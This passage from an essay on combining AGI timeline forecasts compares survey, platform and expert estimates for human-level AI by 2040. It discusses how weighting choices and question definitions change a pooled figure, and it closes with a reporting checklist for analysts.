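| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2023 | About 2032 |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2047 |
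| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 |

The review gives no pooled date and concludes that expert opinion neither shows that AGI will come soon nor rules it out. But its author also reports putting "some weight on all the groups" and concluding, on average, that AGI before 2030 is realistic although many experts expect it much later. That is a pooled forecast with unstated weights. With equal weights, the chance of AGI would reach 25% in 2032, or in 2028 to 2029 if the 2022 superforecasters were left out, so the choice of weights matters quite a lot.

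Outdated numbers can also be easy to miss in a table of separate forecasts. The table has 2027 for Metaculus, but according to the text of the same review, the date had moved to 2029 by February 2026. The review also gives a 20% chance of automating all occupations by 2079, whereas Adamczewski's rerun of the survey analysis gives 2051. Someone calculating a pooled forecast has to enter each number, so they are more likely to notice when two conflict.

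### One figure or several?

Suppose a foundation can spend $1 million on a project that will be worth $2.5 million if human-level AI arrives by 2040 and nothing otherwise. The project is worth funding if the probability is above 40%. Every equal-cluster result in the leave-one-out table is above 40%, so the foundation can approve the project without settling which sources are best. If the project were worth $2 million, the threshold would be 50%, and the decision would depend on whether the safety leaders belong in the pool.

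An analogy from 80,000 Hours also supports pooling, perhaps unintentionally. If 30% of experts say your plane will explode and 70% say it won't, you shouldn't ignore the warning just because the experts disagree. Acting on the warning means treating that 30% share as a substantial probability of an explosion, as a linear pool does.

A single figure of 53% hides the disagreement between the two groups of sources, whose estimates are 22% and 83%. A funder who believes LEAP should reject the project, and one who believes Metaculus should approve it. At least one group is probably badly wrong, and the next few years may show which one, so there is more reason to wait for better information than if all six sources had given 53%.

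The other objection is that the sources are forecasting different events, and definitions alone can produce large gaps. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) had a forecast of 96% from 2,800 people on Metaculus in November 2025. A few weeks earlier, the platform's forecast for the first general AI system had an upper quartile of 2045, so its probability for 2040 was below 75%. The two probabilities were more than 20 points apart, though a headline writer might call both events AGI.

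The split in this pool, though, seems to come mainly from who answered. Definitions don't explain it. ESPAI's HLMI question and the safety leaders' question both cover physical as well as mental work, but the answers were 37% and 80%. LEAP's experts gave only 22% to an easier target that excludes physical work. The age of the forecasts doesn't explain it either, because LEAP's experts answered about two months after the safety leaders. Since nobody knows which group is right, a pool can reasonably average over their disagreement.

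Reporting sources separately doesn't avoid averaging. The 37% for ESPAI already combines results from two answer formats, which give 30% and 50%. Adamczewski notes that anyone strictly opposed to combining different questions would also have to publish the two formats separately, which the survey's organisers did not do.

It is better to publish both the separate and pooled figures, with the separate ones first. A reader who sees 37%, 24%, 72% and 80% for the four clusters will understand that the pooled 53% is a compromise. The pooled figure is most useful to someone with no strong reason to trust one group over another. For a forecast of LEAP's exact event, LEAP's own 22% to 25% is a better choice than the pooled figure.

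### A reporting checklist

An analyst who publishes a pooled forecast should include the following, shown here with the figures from this pool:

- The event and the date: something like human-level AI by the end of 2040, with a note of what each source's definition leaves out.
- Every input, when people answered, and how the analyst got from the published figure to the pooled one. Four of the six inputs here rest on an assumed curve, and the Manifold figure is the shakiest.
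- The clusters and each source's share of the weight, with the reason for any departure from equality.
- The separate figure for each cluster: ESPAI 37%, LEAP 24%, the platforms 72%, the safety leaders 80%.
- The pooled figure and its range when each cluster is left out: 53%, and 44% to 63%.
- The result under at least one other set of weights: 59% by headcount.
- The choices the analyst made after seeing the results, if there were any.
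- A second date. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of a single 50% year.
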